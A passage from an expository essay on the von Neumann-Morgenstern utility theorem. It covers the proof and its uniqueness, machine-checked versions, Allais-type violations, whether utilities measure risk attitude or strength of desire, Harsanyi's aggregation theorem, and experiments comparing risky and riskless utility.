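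0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.57.

This sum is also the expected utility of the original lottery. The agent therefore prefers a 60 per cent chance of A to the original lottery, and the original lottery to a 55 per cent chance of A. The same calculation reduces any two lotteries to chances of A, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

The utilities in this construction are themselves probabilities, and averaging them is simply how one calculates the overall chance of A in a two-stage lottery. The proof makes no appeal to what happens in the long run if the agent gambles many times. (If the agent is indifferent between A and C, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and the same utility for every outcome represents it.)

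With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst one. To cover this case, Fishburn starts with any two lotteries, one of which the agent prefers to the other, and builds the utility scale between them. He then extends the scale to successively wider intervals and shows that the scales for different intervals agree wherever they overlap.

### Why only the zero and the unit are free

Setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 was a choice, and the uniqueness part of the theorem is that there was no other choice to make. Suppose v is another function whose expected values reproduce the agent's preferences. The agent is indifferent between any outcome x and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. The function v must therefore give both the same value:

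v(x) = u(x)·v(best) + (1 − u(x))·v(worst).

Rearranging gives v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a = v(best) − v(worst) and b = v(worst). Because the agent prefers the best outcome to the worst, a is positive. In the parcel example, (10, 9, 0) is ten times (1, 0.9, 0).

The proof uses lotteries at the exact chances where the agent is indifferent, so it depends on the agent having preferences about those lotteries. Fishburn points out that other transformations may be possible when the set of lotteries is less rich. If the coin toss between A and C were the only lottery, and the agent preferred B to it, any value for B between 0.5 and 1 would fit the agent's preferences.

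### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Mathematicians have also written the theorem out for proof assistants, programs that check every inference in a proof. Parsert and Kaliszyk, in *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*, describe a 2018 proof in Isabelle with almost 2,400 lines of code and more than 120 lemmas. It covers finitely many outcomes and proves both directions of the theorem. The text of the proof, *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2026 version), introduces continuity only after proving that a best and a worst lottery exist, so a reader can see which results depend on continuity.

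A 2025 proof in another proof assistant, Lean 4, has a problem in its continuity axiom that no proof checker could have found. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) changes the standard axiom and presents the change as a gain in precision. The standard axiom applies only when M lies strictly between L and N in the agent's preferences. Li's version applies whenever the agent prefers L to N and M is between them or exactly as good as either one.

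So let M be L itself. Li's axiom then requires some mixture of L and N to be strictly better than L. But Li also proves from independence that L is strictly better than every such mixture. Both can be true only if the agent never strictly prefers one lottery to another. The checked proof that a utility function exists is correct, but it covers only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries, and for them the theorem is trivial. Li's sample agent for choosing between stocks is one of them, because its placeholder code treats every lottery as at least as good as every other.

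Lopez-Wild makes the same slip in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, which introduces the classical theorem with a continuity axiom that allows ties. Ordinary expected utility maximisers violate this axiom. Parsert and Kaliszyk also allow ties, but this causes no trouble because they require only that some chance between 0 and 1, endpoints included, makes the agent indifferent. They also prove the other direction, that expected utility maximisers satisfy the axioms. This guards against the slip, because no such proof is possible for Li's version of continuity. Li does prove that expected utility maximisers satisfy independence.

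None of this affects the VNM theorem, but someone who cites a machine-checked proof should still read the axioms, because the machine checks only what follows from them. The examples around a proof need reading too. Li illustrates uniqueness by giving holidays in Paris, Rome and a remote village utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, and lists 5, 3.5 and 1 as an equivalent set. But multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives Rome 3.8. With 3.5, the traveller would be indifferent between Rome and a lottery with a 62.5 per cent chance of Paris, and otherwise the village, instead of one with a 70 per cent chance.

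### How much the numbers add to a ranking

Shah's compression uses one number for each outcome, but the choice of scale fixes the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. For N outcomes, that leaves N − 2 numbers to find in addition to the ranking, or 98 for 100 outcomes. The original parcel example has three outcomes, A, B and C, so there is only one number to find.

The value of u(B) determines how the agent trades the risk of losing the parcel against the chance of getting it today. If u(B) = 0.9, the agent will accept one more percentage point of risk in return for at least nine more points of chance of getting it today, with both increases taken from the chance of getting it tomorrow. If u(B) = 0.1, a ninth of a point is enough. According to the theorem, this exchange rate is the same whether the parcel is almost certain to arrive or the chance of loss is already 80 per cent.

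This is a strong prediction, and it contains most of the content of the axioms. Anybody could ask an agent what chance of A it finds as good as B and record the answer, without assuming the axioms. The theorem adds that if the answer is 90 per cent, the agent must also be indifferent between a 45 per cent chance of A and a 50 per cent chance of B, with C as the alternative in both cases. If it isn't, the 90 per cent describes only the original comparison and does not work as a utility.

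In practice an observer can only narrow down u(B). Offering the coin toss shows whether u(B) is above or below 0.5, a gamble at 75 or 25 per cent halves the remaining range, and ten such questions locate u(B) to within about a thousandth. For 100 outcomes this takes 980 questions. The observer can then predict most of the agent's other choices, but not the very close ones. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the observer cannot ask about each one, and the theorem does not guarantee that an algorithm could calculate their utilities. Lopez-Wild therefore develops a version of the theorem for computable utility functions.

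The numbers represent only which gambles the agent accepts. "The utility of B is 0.9" means that the agent finds arrival tomorrow exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of arrival today and a 10 per cent chance of never getting the parcel. We cannot infer from the number why the agent is indifferent at those odds.

### Choices that no utility function fits

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, go through a well-known pair of choices, a version of the Allais paradox, that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979. Most people chose $3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Most people also chose a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. With the utility of $0 set to 0, the first preference requires

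u($3,000) > 0.8·u($4,000),

and the second requires 0.25·u($3,000) < 0.2·u($4,000), which is the same as

u($3,000) < 0.8·u($4,000).

No utilities for these sums of money are consistent with both preferences. A person who has both violates independence, because the second pair of lotteries is the first pair mixed with a 75 per cent chance of nothing.

A general test for patterns like this is to compare a random mixture of the preferred options with the same mixture of the rejected ones. Suppose a random draw decides which of the two choices a person faces, with probability 1/5 for the choice that includes the sure $3,000 and 4/5 for the other. If she always gets the option she preferred, she has a 20 per cent chance of $3,000, a 16 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 64 per cent chance of nothing. She has exactly the same chances if she always gets the option she rejected. An expected utility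 maximiser who strictly prefers one option in each pair must also strictly prefer the mixture of her preferred options to the mixture of the rejected ones. That is impossible here because the two mixtures are the same lottery, so this person's preferences cannot be those of an expected utility maximiser.

A standard theorem about linear inequalities shows that every refutation has this form. Some utility function fits a finite list of strict preferences unless mixing the preferred lotteries and mixing the rejected ones, with the same weights, produces the same lottery. In the ticket buyer's cycle the weights are equal, because each of his three tickets is preferred once and rejected once.

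The test needs strict preferences, and a choice doesn't always show one. Someone who is indifferent between the options might choose any of them. An experimenter can check for indifference by adding a few dollars to the rejected option. If the person likes money and still turns it down, her preference was strict.

Which axiom a refuting pattern of choices violates depends partly on which list of axioms is used. Fishburn describes a 1953 list by Israel Herstein and John Milnor that requires independence only for indifferent lotteries and even-chance mixtures, and makes up for this with a stronger continuity axiom. He also gives a list that omits transitivity because it follows from the other axioms. Exactly the same agents satisfy each of these lists. A refutation shows that an agent is not one of them, but attributing the failure to a particular axiom requires a further argument about which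 list is the natural one.

By contrast, no finite set of choices can show whether an agent satisfies continuity, even when the options include gambles. Suppose an agent refuses to trade B for a gamble on A at 99 per cent, at 99.9 per cent and at 99.99 per cent. It might refuse at every chance short of certainty, which would violate continuity, or it might have u(B) = 0.99999 and accept any chance above 99.999 per cent. Further refusals would raise the lower bound on u(B) but never rule out a value below 1.

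The general test shows that this holds beyond the example. If an agent satisfies the other three axioms, independence implies that it prefers any mixture of its preferred options to the same mixture of the rejected ones. The two mixtures are therefore never identical, so some ordinary utility function always fits the agent's record of choices. To find out whether an agent really gives absolute priority to avoiding loss, one would have to look at how it works, for instance by reading a program's code to see whether it compares the chance of loss first.

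### Why any outcome can have the highest number

The easy direction of the theorem shows that the axioms don't restrict which utilities an agent assigns to outcomes. An agent can assign any numbers to the outcomes and satisfy the axioms by preferring whichever lottery has the higher expected value. Its preferences are complete and transitive because the order of the numbers is. They satisfy independence because the expected value of pL + (1 − p)N is p·EU(L) + (1 − p)·EU(N), so mixing the same N into two lotteries scales both expected values by p and adds the same amount to each, which preserves their order when p > 0. They satisfy continuity because a mixture's expected value changes continuously with p. The proof is the same whether the numbers come from a careful ethical theory or from rolling dice.

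A Russian roulette example, which Koch and colleagues take from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, shows what this allows. A player must choose between a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the 1/7 chance is better. But if choosing it also lowers the player's utility by more than 1/42, the difference between the two chances of survival, the player maximises expected utility by choosing the more dangerous game. Koch and colleagues say that such a loss makes little sense here, although it could be reasonable in other settings, for instance when the safer of two treatments is expensive. This judgement about the player's values has no support in the axioms.

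Gelman and Mikhaeil had argued that a stranger kind of utility violates the VNM axioms. This utility depends on both what happened and what would have happened under the other choice, and it too can favour the more dangerous game. Koch and colleagues prove that it satisfies all four axioms, as long as the description of an outcome includes what would have happened otherwise. The two sides disagreed partly because they applied the axioms to different sets of outcomes.

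The axioms also don't let an observer infer the agent's utility for one outcome from its utilities for others. An observer who has measured the agent's utilities for 99 outcomes, and found them all sensible, can't infer anything from the axioms about its utility for the hundredth.

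## Reading the utility numbers: attitude to risk or strength of desire

An agent's utilities are derived from its choices between gambles, and it might turn down a gamble for reasons unrelated to how much it minds waiting. So a utility of 0.9 for arrival tomorrow, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (today), doesn't necessarily mean that the agent barely minds waiting. The difference between attitude to risk and strength of desire is easiest to see with money, because a gamble for money can be compared with its average payoff.

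### Certainty equivalents and curvature

Suppose someone's choices between gambles fit the utility function u(x) = √x, where x is in dollars. A coin toss between $0 and $100 has expected utility ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. The utility of $25 is also 5, so this person finds the toss as good as $25 for sure, and $25 is called the certainty equivalent of the toss. The toss pays $50 on average, so the person would give up as much as $25 of the average payoff to avoid the gamble. Economists call this difference the risk premium.

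*What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2019) starts from the usual definition, on which an agent is risk averse with respect to some good, such as money, if it always prefers a sure quantity of the good to a gamble with that quantity as its average. An agent that maximises expected utility is risk averse in this sense exactly when its utility function is strictly concave, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A straight line between two points on the graph of such a function lies below the curve. The expected utility of a gamble between the two corresponding sums is a point on that line, directly below the point on the curve that gives the utility of the gamble's average payoff.

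A stronger definition also covers choices between two gambles. It requires the agent to dislike any change that spreads the payoffs further apart without changing their average. Schmidt and Zank (2013) point out in *Chance Theory* that the two definitions are equivalent under expected utility, but not always in other theories.

In the 1960s Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt proposed a measure of how risk averse a person is at a given level of wealth x:

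A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

Here u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Changing the zero of the utility scale affects neither, and changing the unit multiplies both by the same number, so A(x) is the same for every utility function that represents the person's preferences. For u(x) = √x, A(x) = 1/(2x).

For a small gamble with an average payoff of zero, the risk premium is roughly half the variance of the payoff times A(x). Suppose a person has $100 and faces a fair toss to win or lose $10. The variance is 100, so the formula gives a premium of ½ × 100 × 1/200, or 25 cents, which is very close to the exact value. If the same person had $10,000, they would pay only a quarter of a cent to avoid the toss.

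### Two people who accept the same gambles

Ruth and Carl both rank gambles by the expected value of √x. They would make the same choices among any gambles for money, but for different reasons. Each extra dollar matters less to Ruth the more money she has, and $25 is worth half as much to her as $100. She has no feelings about risk as such. Carl values every dollar equally, but he dislikes gambling.

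In 1982 the decision analysts James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed a way to describe this difference. They used one function, v, for the strength of a person's preferences when nothing is uncertain, and another, h, for the person's attitude to gambles over amounts of v. The utility function that we infer from gambles combines the two:

u(x) = h(v(x)).

Ruth has v(x) = √x and h(v) = v, while Carl has v(x) = x and h(v) = √v. Many other combinations produce the same u. Inga, for example, has v(x) = x^0.8 and h(v) = v^0.625, and because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, she accepts the same gambles. So does Otto, who has v(x) = x^0.25 and h(v) = v². He likes risk, but the value he gets from each extra dollar falls so quickly that he still turns down the coin toss if he can have $30 instead.

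The Arrow-Pratt measure splits into two corresponding parts:

A_u(x) = A_v(x) + A_h(v(x)) · v′(x).

Ruth's risk aversion comes entirely from the term for v and Carl's entirely from the term for h. For Inga the terms are 0.2/x and 0.3/x, so two fifths of her risk aversion comes from the falling value of extra money and the rest from her dislike of risk.

We could distinguish these people by asking a question that involves no chance, such as whether the step from $0 to $25 matters as much to them as the step from $25 to $100. Ruth would say the two steps matter equally. Carl would say the second matters three times as much, and Inga would say that about $42 is halfway in value between $0 and $100. Economists who accept only ordinal utility would object that such answers rely on introspection, although trade-offs between sure options can sometimes give the same information.

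### The gambler who would not risk his book

The philosopher Bengt Hansson described a case in 1988 in which confusing the two explanations leads to an obvious mistake. In Stefánsson and Bradley's retelling, a professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He refuses to exchange it for an even chance of no copies or three, although the gamble would give him one and a half copies on average. A decision analyst trained in the VNM approach concludes that he is risk averse. The gambler says this is nonsense, because his profession has taught him to be neutral about risk. A second and third copy would be almost worthless to him, so he would be risking a book he likes for almost no gain.

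By the standard definition, this refusal shows risk aversion with respect to copies of the book. The analyst is wrong only if he thinks this aversion explains the refusal. He could have checked by offering the gambler bets for money. If the gambler accepts fair bets for moderate sums, a general dislike of gambling probably doesn't explain why he keeps his book.

John Watkins had made the opposite complaint in 1977. He thought a person could value every dollar equally and still, by temperament, turn down bets with a positive average payoff. Carl is such a person, and an economist who knew only his choices between gambles might wrongly report that each extra dollar matters less to him the more he has.

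Decision theorists sometimes reply that people can't really tell how much they value outcomes without thinking about gambles. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the gambler's explanation only requires him to know that spare copies are of little use to him, and people do know things like that without measuring anything precisely. They accept, however, that Watkins's and Hansson's objections need a way of measuring utility that does not already assume the VNM framework. Without one, they say, the objections could count as "literally meaningless".

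### What goes into the theorem and what comes out

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the classic argument against reading VNM utilities as strengths of desire in 1957. Baccelli and Mongin reconstruct it as follows. Suppose an agent prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

and rearranging gives

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

The axioms concern only which lotteries the agent prefers, not how strongly it prefers them. The rearranged line therefore doesn't show that the agent prefers w to x more strongly than it prefers y to z, although it is natural to read it that way. To justify that reading, one would need further axioms that connect the agent's gambles with its strengths of preference, and a defense of those axioms.

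The theorem is about attitudes to risk, not goals, in the sense that it takes the agent's ranking of outcomes as given. A sure outcome is a lottery with a single prize, so this ranking is already part of the preferences that the theorem assumes. The utility function reproduces the ranking and adds a spacing between the outcomes, which comes entirely from the agent's choices between gambles.

Suppose two agents rank all outcomes the same way but have different utility functions, u₁ and u₂. Then u₁ = k(u₂) for some increasing function k, and if k does more than change the zero and unit, the agents disagree about some gambles. For utility functions of money, Pratt proved in 1964 that k is concave exactly when the first agent's certainty equivalent is never higher than the second's for the same gamble. The utilities therefore describe how cautious each agent is, relative to the other, in pursuing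 outcomes they rank identically. The ranking itself is taken as given, whether or not the top outcome is a sensible thing to want.

"Attitude to risk" in this sense covers both Ruth's reason for turning down a gamble and Carl's. The same ambiguity affects the parcel example. An agent with utilities (10, 9, 0) for arrival today, arrival tomorrow and no parcel is more cautious than one with utilities (10, 1, 0). This may be because it hardly minds a day's delay, or it may mind the delay very much and still refuse to gamble with the parcel. An analyst who measures the 9 with gambles learns something that the ranking did not contain, but still does not know how much the agent minds waiting.

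### Is there anything else for the numbers to measure?

Many who developed the theory thought that the numbers only describe choices between gambles. Schmidt and Zank note that Leonard Savage, as well as Luce and Raiffa, had warned that the utility function need not measure strength of preference between sure outcomes, because it reflects attitudes to wealth and risk together. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that the older "measurable utility" and the VNM kind come from different measuring procedures, so they need not agree. In 1958 William Baumol called VNM utility "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

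The square-root example makes sense of Baumol's apparently contradictory phrase. We could rank gambles by the square of their expected utility instead, and the order would be the same, because squaring preserves the order of numbers that are not negative. On the new scale, every gamble scores its certainty equivalent in dollars, and every sure sum scores its own amount. The coin toss between $0 and $100 scores 25, for example, as does a sure $25. The same preferences can therefore be described with the value of each extra dollar either falling or constant. The utilities of sums of money are cardinal only if we insist that the value of a gamble is an average of the values of its prizes, and the preferences themselves don't require that.

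John Harsanyi thought that the utility numbers also measure how important a prize is to someone. He argued that people accept poor odds for a prize because it is very important to them, so we can infer its importance from the odds they accept. (Stefánsson and Bradley, though, cite a 1977 work of his for the view that utility merely represents choice.) Harsanyi also held that the axioms exclude any enjoyment or dislike of gambling itself. They do exclude some such attitudes. For example, someone who likes the suspense of a two-stage draw treats it differently from a single draw with the same chances, which the VNM setup does not allow. But Carl dislikes risk and satisfies every axiom, so the axioms alone do not establish Harsanyi's reading.

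John Broome defends a similar conclusion in a different way. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he suggests that saying how much better one outcome is than another may have no precise meaning until we specify a way of weighing them against each other, such as weighing them in gambles. If this is right, Carl has no true scale of value apart from his gambles, so utility cannot misrepresent it. This position is coherent, but there are other ways of weighing outcomes, for instance across different times or people. If they lead to different scales, someone who prefers the scale based on gambles needs a reason for choosing it.

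The best reason to want the numbers to measure something is that people use them in explanations. Most people would rather have a billion dollars than an even chance of two billion. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, give the usual explanation that the first billion buys things that matter much more than anything the second could buy. This explains the choice only if the falling value of extra money is a fact about the person independent of the choice. If a concave utility function only summarizes the gambles a person refuses, then "she refused because her utility function is concave" adds little to the fact that she refuses gambles of this kind.

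Stefánsson and Bradley add that advice has the same requirement. An adviser who recommends an option because it has the highest expected utility needs utilities that exist before the client chooses. The adviser could infer them from simpler gambles, so this objection is not decisive on its own. But the adviser would then apply the client's caution about simple gambles to a more important decision, without knowing whether that caution reflects what the client wants or a dislike of risk that the client might prefer to overcome.

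### Adding up the utilities of different people

The meaning of the utility numbers matters most in ethics, because utilitarians want to add up how well off people are. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seemed to support them. Suppose that each member's preferences and the ranking used for the group as a whole satisfy the VNM axioms, and that two lotteries are tied in the group ranking whenever every member is indifferent between them. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

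The proof starts from the condition about indifference, which implies that the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each member's expected utility is the average of the two original values, and so is the group's. Mixing in any other proportion gives the corresponding weighted average, and only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant behaves this way.

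Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that this is not yet utilitarianism, because VNM utilities may not measure how well off people are. John Weymark developed the objection in detail in 1991. Suppose that Carl has a twin with the same attitudes, and that each man's wellbeing is proportional to his money. We can either give each of them $26, or toss a coin and give one of them $100 and the other nothing. Both men prefer the $26, because to each of them the toss is only as good as $25. The sum of their VNM utilities is also higher for the equal payments, at 2√26, or about 10.2, compared with 10 for the toss. But their total wellbeing is 52 with the equal payments and 100 with the toss, however the coin lands. A utilitarian who adds up wellbeing must therefore toss the coin against the wishes of both men.

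If the two people were like Ruth, their wellbeing would be the square root of their money, and there would be no conflict. Harsanyi's sum measures total wellbeing only for people like her. For the twins, it ranks $50 each above $100 for one of them, although total wellbeing is the same, thereby favoring equality for its own sake. Weymark concluded that Harsanyi had proved a representation theorem, which supports utilitarianism only if someone shows independently that VNM utility measures wellbeing.

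The example assumes that people have amounts of wellbeing that don't depend on how they gamble. Anyone who doubts this, as Broome does, can accept Harsanyi's conclusion, but "maximise total wellbeing" would then mean little more than "rank lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions". The example is also a problem for a utilitarian who does believe in such amounts, because overriding a unanimous preference needs some justification.

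### Measuring utility with and without risk

Whether real people resemble Ruth or Carl is partly an empirical question, and experimenters have tried to answer it by measuring each person's utility in two ways. In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) recruited 50 economics students in France and used the answers of 47. The questions were about large hypothetical sums in francs, at about six to the dollar.

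To measure utility with gambles, they first looked for the sum t₁ that made a student indifferent between two options:

- a one-third chance of t₁, and otherwise 1,000 francs
- a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and otherwise 2,000 francs

For an expected utility maximiser, this indifference means that

u(t₁) − u(5,000) = 2[u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

They then replaced the 5,000 francs with t₁ and looked for t₂, and continued in this way up to t₆. The right-hand side is the same each time, so the sums of money are equally spaced in utility. They remain equally spaced even if people give the one-third chance too much or too little weight, because that changes only the factor of 2, and by the same amount at every step.

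To measure strength of preference, they asked the same students for a sum s₂ such that the step from t₁ to s₂ mattered as much as the step from 5,000 francs to t₁, and so on up to s₆. The average top sum was 26,810 francs in the gambles and 30,161 francs in the judgements. The differences between the two scales were not statistically significant at any step. On both scales, an extra franc was worth less as the sums grew. In the gambles, for example, the first step was about 3,050 francs and the last, which was equal in value, was about 4,650.

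Another way of using gambles gave a different answer. For 34 of the students, Abdellaoui and colleagues also found the certainty equivalent of a two-thirds chance of t₆, with 5,000 francs otherwise. Under expected utility, this sum should lie two thirds of the way up the scale, at t₄, which averaged about 18,000 francs, but it averaged only about 13,300. The discrepancy disappeared when they applied prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, in which people weight probabilities unevenly. Earlier studies had suggested that people treat a two-thirds chance roughly as if it were 51 per cent. That puts the certainty equivalent about halfway up the scale, close to t₃, which averaged about 14,200 francs.

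This is the best evidence that the numbers from gambles can match strength of preference, but it does not show that the VNM reading is right. The numbers matched only after a correction that expected utility theory does not allow. They also varied widely between students, so a test on 47 people could easily miss a real difference of about 10 per cent. The agreement holds for averages, not for individuals. The experimenters suggest that the match is unsurprising, because students answering the gambling questions are probably comparing the steps between sums anyway.

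Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) later avoided introspection by comparing gambles with choices about when to receive money. In *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, they tested the view, which they trace to Arrow and to Luce and Raiffa, that a cardinal utility has no meaning outside the kind of choice it came from. They measured the certainty equivalents of gambles and the immediate payments that people considered exactly as good as one payment now and another later. The analysis used 65 students in Rotterdam, who answered hypothetical questions about sums up to €1,000, and 50 in Paris, who had a one in twenty chance of playing one of the questions about gains for real, for up to €200.

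In both cities, after allowing for uneven weighting of probabilities, utility was concave for gains in gambles and close to linear for gains over time. In Paris, 86 per cent of the students had concave utility for gains in gambles, but only 34 per cent had it for gains over time. If both kinds of choice reflected a single scale of desire, students with strongly curved utility in one should tend to have it in the other. The correlations for gains were 0.14 in Rotterdam and −0.04 in Paris, neither distinguishable from zero. Random errors in people's answers would weaken any correlation, but they would not make one average curve concave and the other straight. People's ability to save or borrow is a more serious problem. Someone who receives €200 in June need not spend it in June, so even a person for whom extra spending quickly loses its value might simply add up payments received at different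 times.

Snacks and drinks are harder to save than money, at least in that nobody can borrow against them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019) gave 60 people in New York eight snacks and eight drinks each, then offered them choices about gaining or losing some, one of which counted for real. In the choices without risk, one option was always a balanced bundle, such as four of each. A person who cared only about the total would have chosen the unbalanced bundle half the time. The participants chose it 41 per cent of the time when gaining items and 40 per cent when losing them, so they preferred to spread both gains and losses across the two goods, which fits concave utility in both cases.

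With gambles over the same goods, the participants were cautious about gains but took more risks with losses. When the goods were drinks, they chose the riskier option 30 per cent of the time for gains and 54 per cent for losses. A concave utility function for losses cannot explain that pattern on its own. At the individual level, the curvature of utility measured with risk was again almost unrelated to the curvature measured without it, with correlations of 0.18 for gains and 0.12 for losses.

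Choices between sure bundles reveal only a ranking of bundles, so to compare the two kinds of curvature, Chung and colleagues had to assume that the value of a bundle is the value of its snacks plus the value of its drinks, like the tenant's values for rent and commute. If having a snack makes a drink worth more, people may prefer balanced bundles for that reason, and the lack of correlation between the two kinds of curvature is weaker evidence.

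In the most unusual comparison, *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, Bujold, Seak and colleagues (2021) trained two monkeys to choose between amounts of blackcurrant juice. To measure utility without risk, they recorded how reliably each monkey chose the larger of two slightly different amounts, on the assumption that a more reliable choice reflects a larger difference in utility. Suppes was interested in this kind of measurement. Savage's example of the pony and the bicycles has less force here, because all the options are amounts of the same juice. Utility measured without risk was close to linear, whereas utility measured from gambles was strongly curved, and the two did not correlate from day to day. However, the monkeys saw the amounts as lines at different heights on a screen, so their reliability may partly reflect how well they could tell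 the lines apart, which would be about the same at every height.

Taken together, the experiments are evidence against simply assuming that utilities derived from gambles measure how much people want things. They give less guidance on what the right measure would be, because the methods that don't involve risk also disagree with each other. Direct judgements showed each additional amount of money being worth less to people than the last, but choices over time did not. People may have no single scale of desire to compare the utilities with.

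### Can expected utility keep the two apart?

Alaoui and Penta argue that the economist Menahem Yaari was mistaken when he complained in 1987 that expected utility leaves a person's attitudes to risk and to wealth "forever bonded together". They suppose that, besides money m, the agent can have a second good y that serves as a yardstick. When nothing is uncertain, the agent ranks combinations of the two by f(m) + y, so f(m) gives the value of money in units of y. They also assume that the amount of y the agent has never affects its ranking of gambles for money.

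With the VNM axioms, it follows that u(m) = g(f(m)), which has the same form as Dyer and Sarin's separation. The new part is a restriction on g. Adding a fixed amount of y shifts the input of g without changing the agent's ranking of gambles. By the uniqueness part of the VNM theorem, the shift can therefore change only the zero and the unit of utility, which means that the Arrow-Pratt measure of g is the same everywhere. If that constant is α, then g(x) is either x, when α = 0, or (1 − e^(−αx))/α. The agent's overall risk aversion is

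A_u(m) = A_f(m) + α · f′(m).

Alaoui and Penta apply this to firms. A profit-maximising firm values every dollar equally, and economists usually infer that it must be risk neutral, although many firms buy insurance. On this account, a firm can value every dollar equally (f(m) = m) and still be risk averse. With α = 0.01, it would value the coin toss between $0 and $100 at about $38, however rich it was.

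The result shows that someone can maximise expected utility and have separate attitudes to money and to risk. But it relies on added information about trade-offs with another good, so it does not refute Luce and Raiffa's point that choices between gambles for money alone cannot separate the two attitudes. The condition on the yardstick is also quite strong, and Carl violates it. Because he values every dollar equally, a unit of the yardstick is as good to him as some fixed sum of money, so having more of it makes him less averse to gambling, just as having more money does. No good could serve as such a yardstick for anyone whose dislike of risk fades as their life goes better.

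Schmidt and Zank separate the two attitudes by giving up expected utility. In their theory, the agent values a gamble's worst outcome with a function v for sure wealth, then adds the expected value of a second function w for possible improvements on that outcome. A coin toss between $0 and $100 is then worth v(0) + ½w(100). They have to require that v is always at least as steep as w, because otherwise improving the worst outcome could make a gamble worth less to the agent. As a result, the agent never prefers a gamble to its average payoff, so the theory excludes anyone who pays more for a lottery ticket than its average payoff because they like the chance of winning.

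## Giving attitudes to risk a function of their own

Carl values every dollar equally but dislikes gambling, and his preferences satisfy the independence axiom, so expected utility theory allows some dislike of risk. It does so only if the dislike can be represented by giving each prize a fixed number, which for Carl is √x for a prize of x dollars. Each percentage point of probability of a prize then adds a hundredth of that prize's number to the lottery's value, whatever else the lottery might pay.

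Many people also seem to care about what Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, calls the "global" properties of a gamble: its minimum, its maximum and its spread. Someone who wants above all to be sure of having something left, for example, cares about the lottery as a whole. Expected utility theory allows for this only if it reduces to how the person values particular outcomes. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, describes the same restriction as neutrality about risk in utility. An expected utility maximiser may be averse to risk in money, but is indifferent between a sure outcome with utility x and any lottery with expected utility x, however widely its utilities are spread.

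In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed how badly this restriction fits everyday caution. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at any level of wealth. If a concave utility function explains this, the next $11 must add less utility than the last $10 did, so the function's slope $11 above her present wealth is at most 10/11 of its slope $10 below it. The same argument applies again $21 higher. After a hundred such steps, when she is $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Rabin's general theorem, as Stefánsson reports it, implies that an expected utility maximiser who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining any sum at all. Rabin himself suggested that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

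### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais had attacked independence more directly in 1953. In Stefánsson and Bradley's version of his example, a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Mixed lottery | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| 11% chance of $1m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

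Many people prefer the sure million to the mixed lottery, but prefer the 10 per cent chance of $5 million to the 11 per cent chance of $1 million. For an expected utility maximiser, the first preference means that

u($1m) > 0.01·u($0) + 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m),

and subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0).

The second preference means that 0.10·u($5m) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m) + 0.89·u($0), and subtracting 0.89·u($0) leaves

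0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m).

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function fits both preferences, however cautious it makes the agent. If u($0) = 0 and u($1m) = 1, an agent prefers the sure million only if u($5m) is below 1.1, and it must then also prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

In each pair in the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery one picks, and on tickets 1 to 11 the second pair is identical to the first. If one should ignore what two lotteries have in common, as independence requires, the two choices are the same. Savage had the usual preferences when he first met the problem, but after reasoning about it he decided they were a mistake and changed them.

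People who keep these preferences can give a reason. In both pairs, the safer option turns ticket 1 from nothing into a million. In the first pair this removes the only chance of ending up with nothing, and in the second it cuts that chance from 90 per cent to 89. They think the guarantee is worth more. (One could also count the regret of missing a sure million as part of the outcome, which changes the question to what an outcome is.)

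### The same caution in every context

Baccelli (2017), in *Risk attitudes in axiomatic decision theory*, argues that the axioms are only partly neutral between attitudes to risk. People can satisfy the VNM axioms whether they always avoid risk, always seek it, or do neither consistently. Among people who show the Allais pattern, too, some dislike every increase in risk and others sometimes prefer a gamble to its average payoff.

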